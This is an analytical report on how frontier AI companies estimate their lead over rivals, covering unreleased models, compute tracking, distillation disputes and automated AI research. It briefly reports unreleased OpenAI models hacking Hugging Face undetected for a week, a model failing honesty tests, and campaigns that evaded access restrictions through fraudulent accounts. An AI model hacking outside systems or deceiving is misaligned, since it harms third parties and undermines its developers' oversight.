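Claude Mythos Preview is the case with the best-documented dates. Anthropic first used an early version internally on 24 February 2026, according to the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks. Anthropic announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April, and released it only to a small number of partners because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. Rivals could have known of it from 26 March, when Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had left a draft blog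 post about it in an unsecured data store. Anthropic then confirmed that early-access customers were already trying the model.

This lag depends on whose access is counted. The first customers waited 30 days at most and the announced partners six weeks. The general public had to wait for Fable 5, a newer model that Anthropic released with safeguards against high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5 on 9 June, 15 weeks after Mythos Preview went into internal use. Restricted releases have become common enough to make the term "release date" ambiguous. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* lists GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind as other models that went only to selected organisations in early 2026.

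OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a lag of at least 27 days. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had been evaluating the unreleased model over the past few days. It released Astra on 3 September, as Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. Part of the delay was unplanned. After other unreleased OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused new training for two weeks, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson said the pause and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by "a certain number of weeks". A rival that estimated Astra's lag from OpenAI's earlier releases would have been wrong.

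AI companies do not release every model they train. OpenAI called off the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026). In August, Anthropic described an internal "Model 2" that it did not plan to release, although its staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that it trains many exploratory models without intending to release them (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026).

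| Model | Earliest known internal date | First wider access | Release lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | not dated here | public launch, 2023 | about 6 months |
| o3 | 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | almost 4 months, if the model did not change |
| GPT-5 | not dated here | public launch, 2025 | at least 3 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, partners only | 6 weeks |
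| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | at least 27 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | 14 August 2026 | no release planned | unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | 29 September 2026 | October launch cancelled | unknown |

The completed lags range from about one month to six months, so the range in the example is realistic. But the cases can't show how likely each lag is. Outsiders know about most of them because a company had a safety concern to explain or lost control of a document, and the lag could be quite different for a model where neither happened.

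A lag also applies to a level of ability rather than to a single model. Anthropic rated Model 2 "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). On 1 September, 18 days after the news about Model 2, Artificial Analysis scored Anthropic's newly released Fable 5.1. Outsiders had no way to find out whether Fable 5.1 was as good as Model 2, so they could not tell whether they had gained access to that level of ability within weeks or were still waiting for it.

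### Models that staff think cannot be released

In November 2026, more than two dozen sources told Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). They said that many employees no longer believed such models could be released safely, and that people at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some reportedly thought the companies should stop training new ones.

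The companies' replies did not contradict this. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

Two dozen sources are good evidence that a hidden margin exists, but "far more powerful" does not measure its size. Employees who fear a release may also be more willing to talk to a reporter than those who don't. The timing makes the claim stronger than it first looks. Axios published it on 24 November, two weeks after Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and a week after Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra, so the hidden margin was a lead over two new flagships. In August, Anthropic had described Model 2 as only a modest step beyond its best released model. Either Anthropic's hidden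 margin grew in those three months or the sources used stronger words for a similar margin.

### Why withholding makes public comparisons less informative

If two companies have the same release lag, the gap between their release dates equals the true lead. Public comparisons are reliable while every company releases its best work after a short delay, because the lags can't differ by much. If every lag is between one and two months, the gap in release dates is wrong by a month at most, but if lags range from one month to a year, it can be wrong by up to 11 months in either direction.

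The frontier on the Epoch index rose by a little under a point a month up to late 2025, so a six-month lag would hide five or six points. That is nearly as much as the average gap between the United States and China.

Withholding models can also make public rankings put companies in the wrong order. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index on 28 October, its OpenAI competitor was GPT-6 Astra, from early September. OpenAI had intended to release GPT-6.1 that month but held it back for reasons unrelated to its score. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it would have beaten Carbon. A company with strict safety rules may look weaker than it is, especially if its strongest models are the ones that fail the safety tests.

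Commercial motives could lengthen lags further. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to become more reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, because releasing them would also speed up competitors' research. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 researchers who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such models internal, and 20% expected public release. These 20 opinions are weak evidence of what companies will do. One participant described a plausible middle course, in which a company trains a large model, keeps it internal, and sells cheaper models distilled from it. Rivals would then see regular releases that were deliberately weaker than the company's best model.

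In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when rivals take longer to see each other's progress. Holding models back for safety lengthens that delay, so it could make a mutual slowdown less likely to hold.

### Computing capacity seen from outside

Rivals cannot test an unreleased model, so they look at the inputs used to make it. Of these, outsiders measure computing capacity best, because large data centres need cooling equipment that is hard to hide, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* points out.

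Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the organisation estimates a site's computing capacity from its cooling equipment. Analysts find the site through news reports, permits or satellite images, then count the cooling units and the fans on each. They use a statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to estimate cooling capacity from these counts, then allow for overheads to estimate the power available for computing. Dividing that by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network, gives the number of chips.

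For instance, if a site has 200 megawatts for computing and each chip draws one kilowatt, an overhead factor of 1.74 implies about 115,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so even if the analysts had identified the chip correctly, the real number would probably be anywhere between 82,000 and 161,000.

A leader comparing two sites has to allow for the error in each estimate. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the true ratio of the sites' sizes is within a factor of about 1.6 of the estimated ratio in 80% of cases, so a rival's site that seems 30% smaller could well be the larger one.

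Permits and company statements often narrow the range of power estimates for a data centre. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates, from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and settled on 147. Errors can be much larger when analysts misidentify equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Standard Amazon buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips despite having no obvious outside fans.

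Missing sites are a bigger problem than errors about known sites. Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. Most of its sites are in the United States. Public permits are harder to find in some other countries, and Chinese operators often roof over the electrical substations that would help identify a site. Public estimates of China's capacity are therefore less certain than those for an American company.

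Outsiders also can't tell from a building who is using it. Epoch AI estimates that a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, has computing power equal to about 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but its page on *Google Omaha* marks the likely user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from cloud providers under terms that are often secret.

Even a perfect count of a company's chips would not show how it divides them between training, research and serving customers. If a rival might use anywhere from 20% to 60% of its capacity for research, that threefold range matters more than Epoch AI's usual error. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that companies report the share of their internal computing that goes to internally deployed models. They recognise that this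 could expose research strategy, and that news of a large shift towards internal use might push competitors to speed up too.

Satellite images are more useful for the forecast in Dafoe's question than for the estimate of current performance. Data center construction is visible long before the chips are running, and Epoch AI projects capacity two or three years ahead. A leader can see whether a rival is likely to have more computing power than the leader next year, while knowing little about what the rival has already trained.

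### A model's size from its speed, price or answers

The number of parameters in a model is a rough guide to how much a company has invested in it, but companies rarely publish that number. Researchers often infer it from how fast the model produces text and how much it costs to use. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that this method is uncertain by a factor of two or more, because speed and price also depend on the hardware and on how the provider runs the model.

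Price alone is an even poorer guide to a model's size. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) compares the prices and sizes of large open models and finds no simple relationship. Many large models use only some of their parameters to produce each word, and even models that use a similar number can have different prices. Many providers also set their prices close to the developer's official price, regardless of their own costs.

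Li's own method estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it knows. A model can't work out by reasoning a fact such as the year a minor museum was founded, so it has to store it, and storage takes parameters. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested 93 open models of known size. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count. When Li predicted each model's size using data from the other models, the typical error was a factor of 1.48, and 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two.

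The 90% interval for a single closed model's size is about a factor of three in each direction, so an estimate of one trillion parameters means a range from a third of a trillion to three trillion. Models that refuse to answer some questions look smaller than they are. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests how well models remember popular texts, which also gives a minimum size. The results suggest that some developers have made each generation much larger, while others have kept model size under a strict ceiling.

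All these methods need access to the model, so they cannot measure one that a rival has not released. Measurements of released models can only suggest what else the rival may have. If a rival with enormous data centres sells only small models, it may be holding back a large one, or it may be using its capacity to serve customers and run experiments.

Size is also a weak guide to ability. Li cites work on reasoning benchmarks in which a model with 7 billion parameters in 2026 matches one with 70 billion in 2023. In Li's data, the number of parameters needed to store obscure facts did not fall over time, so a model's knowledge of such facts can be used to estimate its size. That estimate is less useful to a leader worried about a rival's reasoning or coding, because those abilities have come to need fewer parameters.

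Li also compared the wrong answers that models give about rare facts, since related models tend to make the same mistakes. This comparison helps distinguish a newly trained model from a further-trained version of an old one. A company could use it to check whether a rival's latest releases share an old base, which may mean that a new base is still in preparation.

### Hiring, spending and published results

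Job advertisements and staff profiles are easy to collect but are weaker evidence than a count of cooling units. Charnock and colleagues argue that shifting staff and computing power towards internal use can signal how fast a company is automating its research. Their argument is conceptual, and they give no error rate. A hiring slowdown could mean that AI is doing the work, that money is short or that the company has changed its plans.

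Headcount has probably also become harder to interpret. Charnock and colleagues cite Anthropic as reporting that its staff were on average four times as productive with Mythos Preview. If that is roughly right, a rival that knows how many researchers Anthropic has, but not which models they use, is missing most of what determines their output.

When a site is hard to see, analysts can estimate its capacity from spending. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that rate, a company that spent $19 billion on new sites would get about half a gigawatt. This figure does not account for differences in hardware, discounts, labour costs and taxes, and a company may keep paying for a building for years after it opens.

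Spending and capacity figures are also easy to mistake for independent pieces of evidence. Epoch AI's $9 billion cost figure for the Omaha site is 237 megawatts multiplied by $38 billion a gigawatt. Only spending figures from another source, such as company accounts, could be used to check the satellite estimate. Accounts normally report quarterly or annual totals, so they are unlikely to show that a rival has wasted one large training run.

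Published results come closest to showing what an unreleased model can do. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 10 August 2026) describes how an "unreleased research version of Claude" made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Mathematicians had already proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2%. By November, an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of Claude to present a proof of the full hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped to solve hundreds of other problems, according to Mills.

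A correct proof is firm evidence of a minimum level of ability, since Anthropic could not have published it without something able to find it. Any error in judging the model by the proof would be an underestimate, because the model could be much better than the result required. A result in mathematics is also little help in judging a rival's coding or AI research, and readers seldom learn how many attempts failed or how much computing power the successful one used. Anthropic said when it announced the August result that it did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. An outsider who used the August paper to judge how close Anthropic was to a proof would have been surprised within about three months.

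Rivals can learn more from such a result by giving their own internal models the same problem. If a company's model solves it quickly, the company is probably not far behind on that kind of task. The test is fair only if the model has not seen the published solution, either in training or through a search tool.

Accidents sometimes reveal information about unreleased models. The draft about Mythos Preview gave rivals 12 days' notice of the announcement, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that OpenAI had unreleased models capable of hacking another company. Even a company's knowledge of its own systems can be incomplete, since OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later, according to Fortune.

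### An outside evaluator's access

If somebody could test both companies' internal models at the same time, the leader would not have to guess how far behind its rival was. METR had this access in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let it use their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them and how fast progress was. One METR researcher worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

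The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, so METR may have been testing it before rivals knew it existed.

For the exercise, METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report on the industry, and companies could redact or anonymise information about themselves. The exercise was not meant to tell companies how they compared with their rivals. METR made efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies", explaining that its work depends on good relationships with them. An evaluator that published a ranking might not get the same access again, because at least one company would have reason to regret taking part.

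### What a confidential comparison could tell a leader

With the same access, an evaluator could compare the companies privately by giving each one's best internal model the same tests and telling each company only whether it was ahead.

An evaluator could considerably reduce the leader's uncertainty just by reporting which company is ahead. In the example at the start, the leader had a one in three chance of being behind. If an evaluator that is right 90% of the time reports that the leader is ahead, that chance falls to about 5%, and the average lead rises from 1.7 months to 2.8. This assumes that whichever company reached the level first is still ahead. If the companies also gave the evaluator dated records of when each model reached the level, the evaluator could calculate the past lead in months without guessing the lags.

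The answer would go out of date quickly. METR published its report on 19 May, nine weeks after the assessment ended, and Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in between. A private answer could arrive sooner, but it too could soon be outdated, because first place among released models changed hands twice within two months that autumn. The evaluator would have to repeat the tests every few weeks to keep a leader informed, but METR planned its next assessment for late 2026.

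Choosing which models to compare would also be hard. A company with many exploratory models may not be sure which is the best, and might not count one that is still in training. Anthropic said in its August report that its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models, so an evaluator that relied on similar tests could declare a tie between models that differed a lot. The evaluator could not say what models a rival would have in six months unless the rival also disclosed its plans and the computing power it had for them.

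Followers would learn from such a comparison too. If only two companies take part and one learns that it is ahead, the other learns that it is behind. In Bossard and colleagues' experiment, players who knew they were behind tried harder. With four participants, a company that learned it was not first would still not know which company was, or by how much.

Charnock and colleagues suggest sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties and publishing only summaries, some after a delay. California's SB 53 already requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. A regulator that received comparable reports from every company could compare the companies, but a leader would learn where it stood only if the regulator were allowed to tell it.

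A leader would also need to know which companies had been left out. METR's four participants did not include xAI or any Chinese company, so being first among them would not have meant being first in the world. Until they approved the use of their information, participants could also withdraw without public notice. If a ranking used the same rule, a company with a model far ahead could withdraw to avoid revealing it, and the evaluator might then tell the second-best company that it was in the lead.

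## How rivals learn from and copy a leader

An evaluator could tell a company that it is ahead, but whether the company stays ahead depends partly on how much its rivals can learn from it. A leak can show a rival how advanced the leader is and save the rival work. Rivals learned from the leaked draft about Claude Mythos Preview that the model existed, but not how to train one like it. They would have learned both from a leaked training recipe.

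Suppose a follower is eight months behind and would need three of those months to find a method the leader already uses. If the method leaks, the lead falls to five months. But if the follower has to wait eight months for chips anyway and could have found the method while it waited, the leak saves it no time.

### How fast secrets spread in other industries

In 1985, the economist Edwin Mansfield published data from 100 American firms on how quickly technical information reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally knew in detail what a new product was and how it worked within about a year. (The second period presumably starts later, when there is a product to describe.)

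These delays are long by the standards of AI. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after it began using the model internally, so a rival that learned of decisions at the speed Mansfield found would first hear of most models when they launched. A rival that knows how a product works may also still be unable to make it.

For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh surveyed managers of American manufacturing research laboratories in 1994. They asked what share of the laboratories' recent innovations each method of protecting a competitive advantage had worked for. Of 3,240 laboratories contacted, 1,478 replied, and the main analysis used 1,165. For new products, secrecy and lead time each worked for just over half of innovations, and patents were the least effective of the main methods. For new manufacturing processes, secrecy was clearly the most effective,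 since outsiders can examine a product more easily than a factory.

Secrecy had also become more important since a similar survey in 1983. Cohen and colleagues compared 33 industries that appeared in both surveys. Secrecy ranked among the top two ways to protect new products in none of these industries in 1983, but in 24 of them in 1994. The two surveys used different scales, so only the rankings are comparable.

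In AI, the released model is the product and its training method is the process. By analogy, a company should be able to hide its training methods for longer than it can hide what its models do. We can't tell from the survey how much longer, because managers reported how often secrecy worked, not how many months it gained them.

### Publication, staff and informal talk

Published research is open to every rival at once, but companies take time to use it. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to measure this delay and found that the most common lag between companies was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation appears only after the second company has done its own research and written it up, so companies must have learned of the work in less time than this.

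Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* credits OpenAI and Google with developing modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models that later put it ahead of Google. OpenAI was more secretive about how it trained o1-preview, its first reasoning model. But when DeepSeek released R1 four months later, it published a description of its own training method. A leader's secret may therefore last only until a follower works it out and publishes it.

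People who change jobs take with them knowledge that never appears in papers, including which experiments failed. More knowledge probably moves this way between American companies than between the United States and China. According to Epoch AI, early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there, and Epoch AI guesses that pay is part of the reason. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor.

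Engineers also learn from rivals without changing jobs. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, observed that engineers often can't find the specialised know-how they need in publications, so they have to develop it themselves or ask someone who has it, often an employee of a competitor. Such conversations leave no record, so their effect on AI leads is very hard to measure. An engineer who wants answers usually has to give some in return, so the leader learns about its rivals too.

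Stealing the leader's model weights would be the fastest way to catch up. The rival would immediately have that model's abilities, though it would not know how to train the next one. If the leader didn't notice the theft, it would wrongly believe it was still ahead. None of the accusations described below involves stolen weights, but this is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened, because a victim might not know about it or might not want to tell anyone.

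### Using a leader's model for research

Anyone who uses a released model can find out what it does well and what it costs to run. A rival can also use the model in its own research. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) alleged that Alibaba had used Claude to help build its infrastructure for developing models, and that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, had used Claude to grade its own models' outputs and filter training data. A leader's released model can therefore speed up research at rival companies as well as at the company that built it.

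American companies also learn from Chinese ones. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used data generated by Moonshot's open model Kimi K2.5 in an early stage of refining its own model, Inkling, according to *America's Open-Model Paradox* by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit using their models' outputs this way, but Moonshot's open model let Thinking Machines do it legally.

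### Accusations of distillation

AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute in 2026 was about Chinese companies distilling American models without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on 23 February, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in all. That month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

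By September, Anthropic had accused seven Chinese companies and was reporting much larger numbers. It gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
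| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The daily averages assume that the first two counts cover all 92 days. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but its daily rate is more than three times as high. Anthropic may have counted DeepSeek's exchanges during an unusually busy two weeks, so the totals are a poor guide to which company relied on Claude most.

On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA named six companies in a warning about industrial-scale distillation of AI models: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government was probably aware of them, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. On 30 September, OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a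 "core cluster" of suspicious activity, but it was unsure whether all of the activity was connected. It had noticed the activity on 1 July and counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it stopped the campaign.

The published evidence for these claims varies. In its February report, Anthropic explained how it had identified the companies. For example, account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the timing of MiniMax's requests fitted its public product plans, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for blaming Moonshot. OpenAI told him that it was withholding further details for security reasons. The government advisory supports the companies' account, but the agencies may have relied partly on the companies'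 own data.

### What the accused companies and their defenders replied

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba did not answer a request for comment in June, when Anthropic first accused it. It also quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who saw the accusations as an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic included SenseTime in its accusations in September.

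China's Ministry of Commerce called the American government's claims about distillation groundless. A spokesperson said distillation is a common, neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).

In July, American officials accused Moonshot of distilling several American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to build Kimi K3. Randy Xian, who works at Moonshot, gave the most specific reply. He pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days deserved a world record. Other AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless", according to *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026).

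Xian's argument is a good reply to the claim about Fable 5, although Artificial Analysis had already tested an earlier release of that model by 9 June. The argument doesn't answer Anthropic's broader claim. In February, five months before K3, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of distilling Claude, and according to its September report, Moonshot's later activity mostly targeted older Opus models. OpenAI's accusation also has a timing problem if applied to K3, because most of the activity OpenAI described came after K3's launch.

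### How much distillation shortens a lead

Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't show how many months the accused firms saved. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted that the disclosures don't measure how important distillation is to Chinese AI as a whole.

Anthropic argued in February that Chinese companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". In September, it said its own experiments had produced significant gains in areas such as coding and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the accused companies had collected, but it didn't publish how large they were. Anthropic also has an interest in this conclusion, because it supports restrictions on chip exports and wants to show that Chinese progress doesn't prove them useless.

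Sceptics accept that distillation helps but doubt that it is decisive. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from a frontier model give a new model's reasoning a good start, but that Chinese companies would not slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* expects an end to distillation to be a temporary setback, worse for independent companies than for large technology companies with plenty of their own data. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* suggests that open models may be easier to distil from than closed ones. If so, a company cut off from Claude could distil from an open model instead.

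ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, may be a useful comparison for judging how much distillation helps. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If distillation saved many months of work, ByteDance should have fallen well behind otherwise similar Chinese companies that used it. But ByteDance differs from most Chinese AI companies in money, data and staff, so its position alone would not be enough to measure the effect of distillation.

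Another test is whether followers fall further behind when they lose access. The measured gap between the best American and Chinese models widened in autumn 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences. But Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the same period, so the timing is only weak evidence that the defences widened the gap.

A follower can't copy a model until the model is available to it, so it needs improvements of its own to overtake the leader. Suppose a leader keeps a new model internal for two months, and a follower then needs three months to collect outputs, train on them and reach the same level. The leader is then five months ahead on any ability the follower can get only by copying. The follower can shorten its three months by reacting quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests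 to that model within 24 hours.

Keeping a model from the public should lengthen the lead, but only if no other company sells a model nearly as good. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview generally available and saw no attempts to distil it. But *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by 30 September, about seven months after first using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic was warning that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Before GLM-5.3 came out, Anthropic had seen Z.ai's researchers try to copy Fable's hacking skills, give up because of Fable's safeguards, and turn to another American company's best model.

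### Computing power, shared methods and private ones

Whatever the route, rivals can copy only what a leader knows, so the damage depends on how much of its lead comes from knowledge. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, and fitted the equation

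ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε,

where *y* is a model's score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and *c* is the computing power used to train it. The term δ depends only on the release period, so it captures methods that have spread across the industry. The term ν depends on the company, so it captures private methods, and ε is whatever is left over for each model. Multiplying computing power by ten raises the left-hand side by 0.79.

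Across all 809 models, computing power explained 32% of the differences in performance, company effects 14% and shared progress about 7%. The remaining 47% was specific to individual models. Even after allowing for company and release period, models near the top of the range used their computing power 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Companies apparently can't reproduce their own best results at will, which should make those results harder for rivals to copy too.

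At the frontier, computing power mattered much more. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B in the first period and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the last, the best score rose from 30% to 85%, or 2.5 on the equation's scale. More computing power contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and company effects 0.3, while model-specific effects subtracted 1.3. (The parts don't quite add up because of rounding.) The computing power behind the best model grew about 5,000-fold. On these figures, a follower with all the leader's methods but far fewer chips would still be well behind.

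This comparison explains how the frontier moved over two years, but a lead depends on how two companies differ at one time. If both have similar computing power, private methods could account for most of the gap between them. The company effects are the relevant evidence, but they are least certain for the companies that matter most. Microsoft used computing power about 60 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. The same formula gives roughly 10 times for OpenAI and 9 for Anthropic, but neither advantage is statistically significant because the errors are so large. Alibaba's Qwen models and Google's models were both at about 7 times.

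A private advantage is hard to convert into months of lead because shared progress was uneven. Shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between early 2023 and late 2024, but in the main estimates all of that gain came by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and there was none afterwards. If the pace had been steady, efficiency would have doubled about every seven months, and a company whose private methods were twice as efficient would have been about seven months ahead.

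A company effect can also arise without the company discovering a secret. Mertens and colleagues list the use of a stronger "teacher" model as one possible cause, so a follower that distilled a rival's model well could appear to have excellent methods of its own.

The study's main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which use a lot of computing power when answering, and relies on outside estimates of how much computation went into training many large closed models. Computing power was still the main driver at the frontier when Mertens and colleagues removed those estimates or added ten reasoning models, though its role was smaller with the reasoning models included. The leading models of late 2026 all came out long after the study's data end, so these percentages may not apply to them.

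### Knowing that something is possible

A follower can learn that a result is possible without learning how to achieve it. Suppose a company has four ideas for solving a problem, each takes two months to test, and exactly one works. If the company tests them in random order, it takes five months on average to find the one that works. If a former employee of the leader reveals which idea works, the company needs only two months.

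If the company learns only that the leader has solved the problem, it still has to test the ideas. The news saves it nothing if it was going to test them all anyway, but can save it years if it had doubted that any of them would work and might never have started. Showing that an idea works therefore helps followers more when the idea had seemed less promising.

Leaders can hide a method much more easily than the fact that it works. OpenAI kept most of o1-preview's training method secret, but releasing the model showed every rival that training a model to reason at length was worth the cost. To hide that too, OpenAI would have had to keep the model private and give up the income from it.

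### Whether closing off research protects a lead

On Dafoe's question about closing off research, evidence from other industries suggests that secrecy often works, especially for methods that outsiders can't see in the product. Mertens and colleagues also found lasting differences in efficiency between companies, which would have been smaller if methods spread immediately. But secrecy delays a follower only until it finds the method itself or another company publishes it. At the frontier, a follower without enough chips would gain little from the method even if it had it.

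Cutting off access to models is harder than withholding a paper. Anthropic wanted the American government to penalise Chinese companies that distilled its models, and pointed out that Alibaba's shares trade in New York. But such penalties affect the whole trade relationship with China. According to Lawfare, the administration planned in June 2026 to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist, but did not go ahead.

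Secrecy also limits what a leader learns about its rivals. A company whose engineers are not allowed to discuss their work will hear less from engineers elsewhere. While its rivals remain open, it can still read what they publish and download their open models, so it loses little. It loses more if they become secretive too.

For example, suppose a company is six months ahead and can judge its lead to within one month. If it will accept no risk of losing first place, it can spend up to five months on testing. It then stops publishing, and its rivals do the same. Its lead grows to eight months, but it can now judge that lead only to within four, so it can spend only four months on testing.

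A leader that keeps its best models internal makes them much harder to copy, but it also can no longer see which of their abilities its rivals are trying to copy. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it learned something about that unreleased work from MiniMax's use of Claude. It learned of Z.ai's interest in hacking skills in the same way.

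## Projections of leads when AI speeds up AI research

A leader that keeps its best models internal can still use them to build the next ones. If the models make its researchers faster, the lead may start to reinforce itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes how better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, which then builds still better systems. It estimates that once AI matches expert researchers at today's running costs, one frontier developer's present computing capacity could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands.

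### What a speed-up does to a lead

Suppose a leading company is 3 months of normal progress ahead of a follower, where "normal" means the pace before AI helped much. The leader now works at 2 times the normal pace and the follower at 1.5 times. Over six months, the leader makes 12 months of normal progress and the follower makes 9, so the capability gap grows from 3 months of normal progress to 6. At its current pace, the follower would need 4 months to make that much progress, so it is only 4 months behind.

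The follower would be 9 months behind if it had stayed at normal pace, and 1.5 months behind if it had matched the leader's pace from the start. A leader that knows only its own speed-up can't tell which of these is happening.

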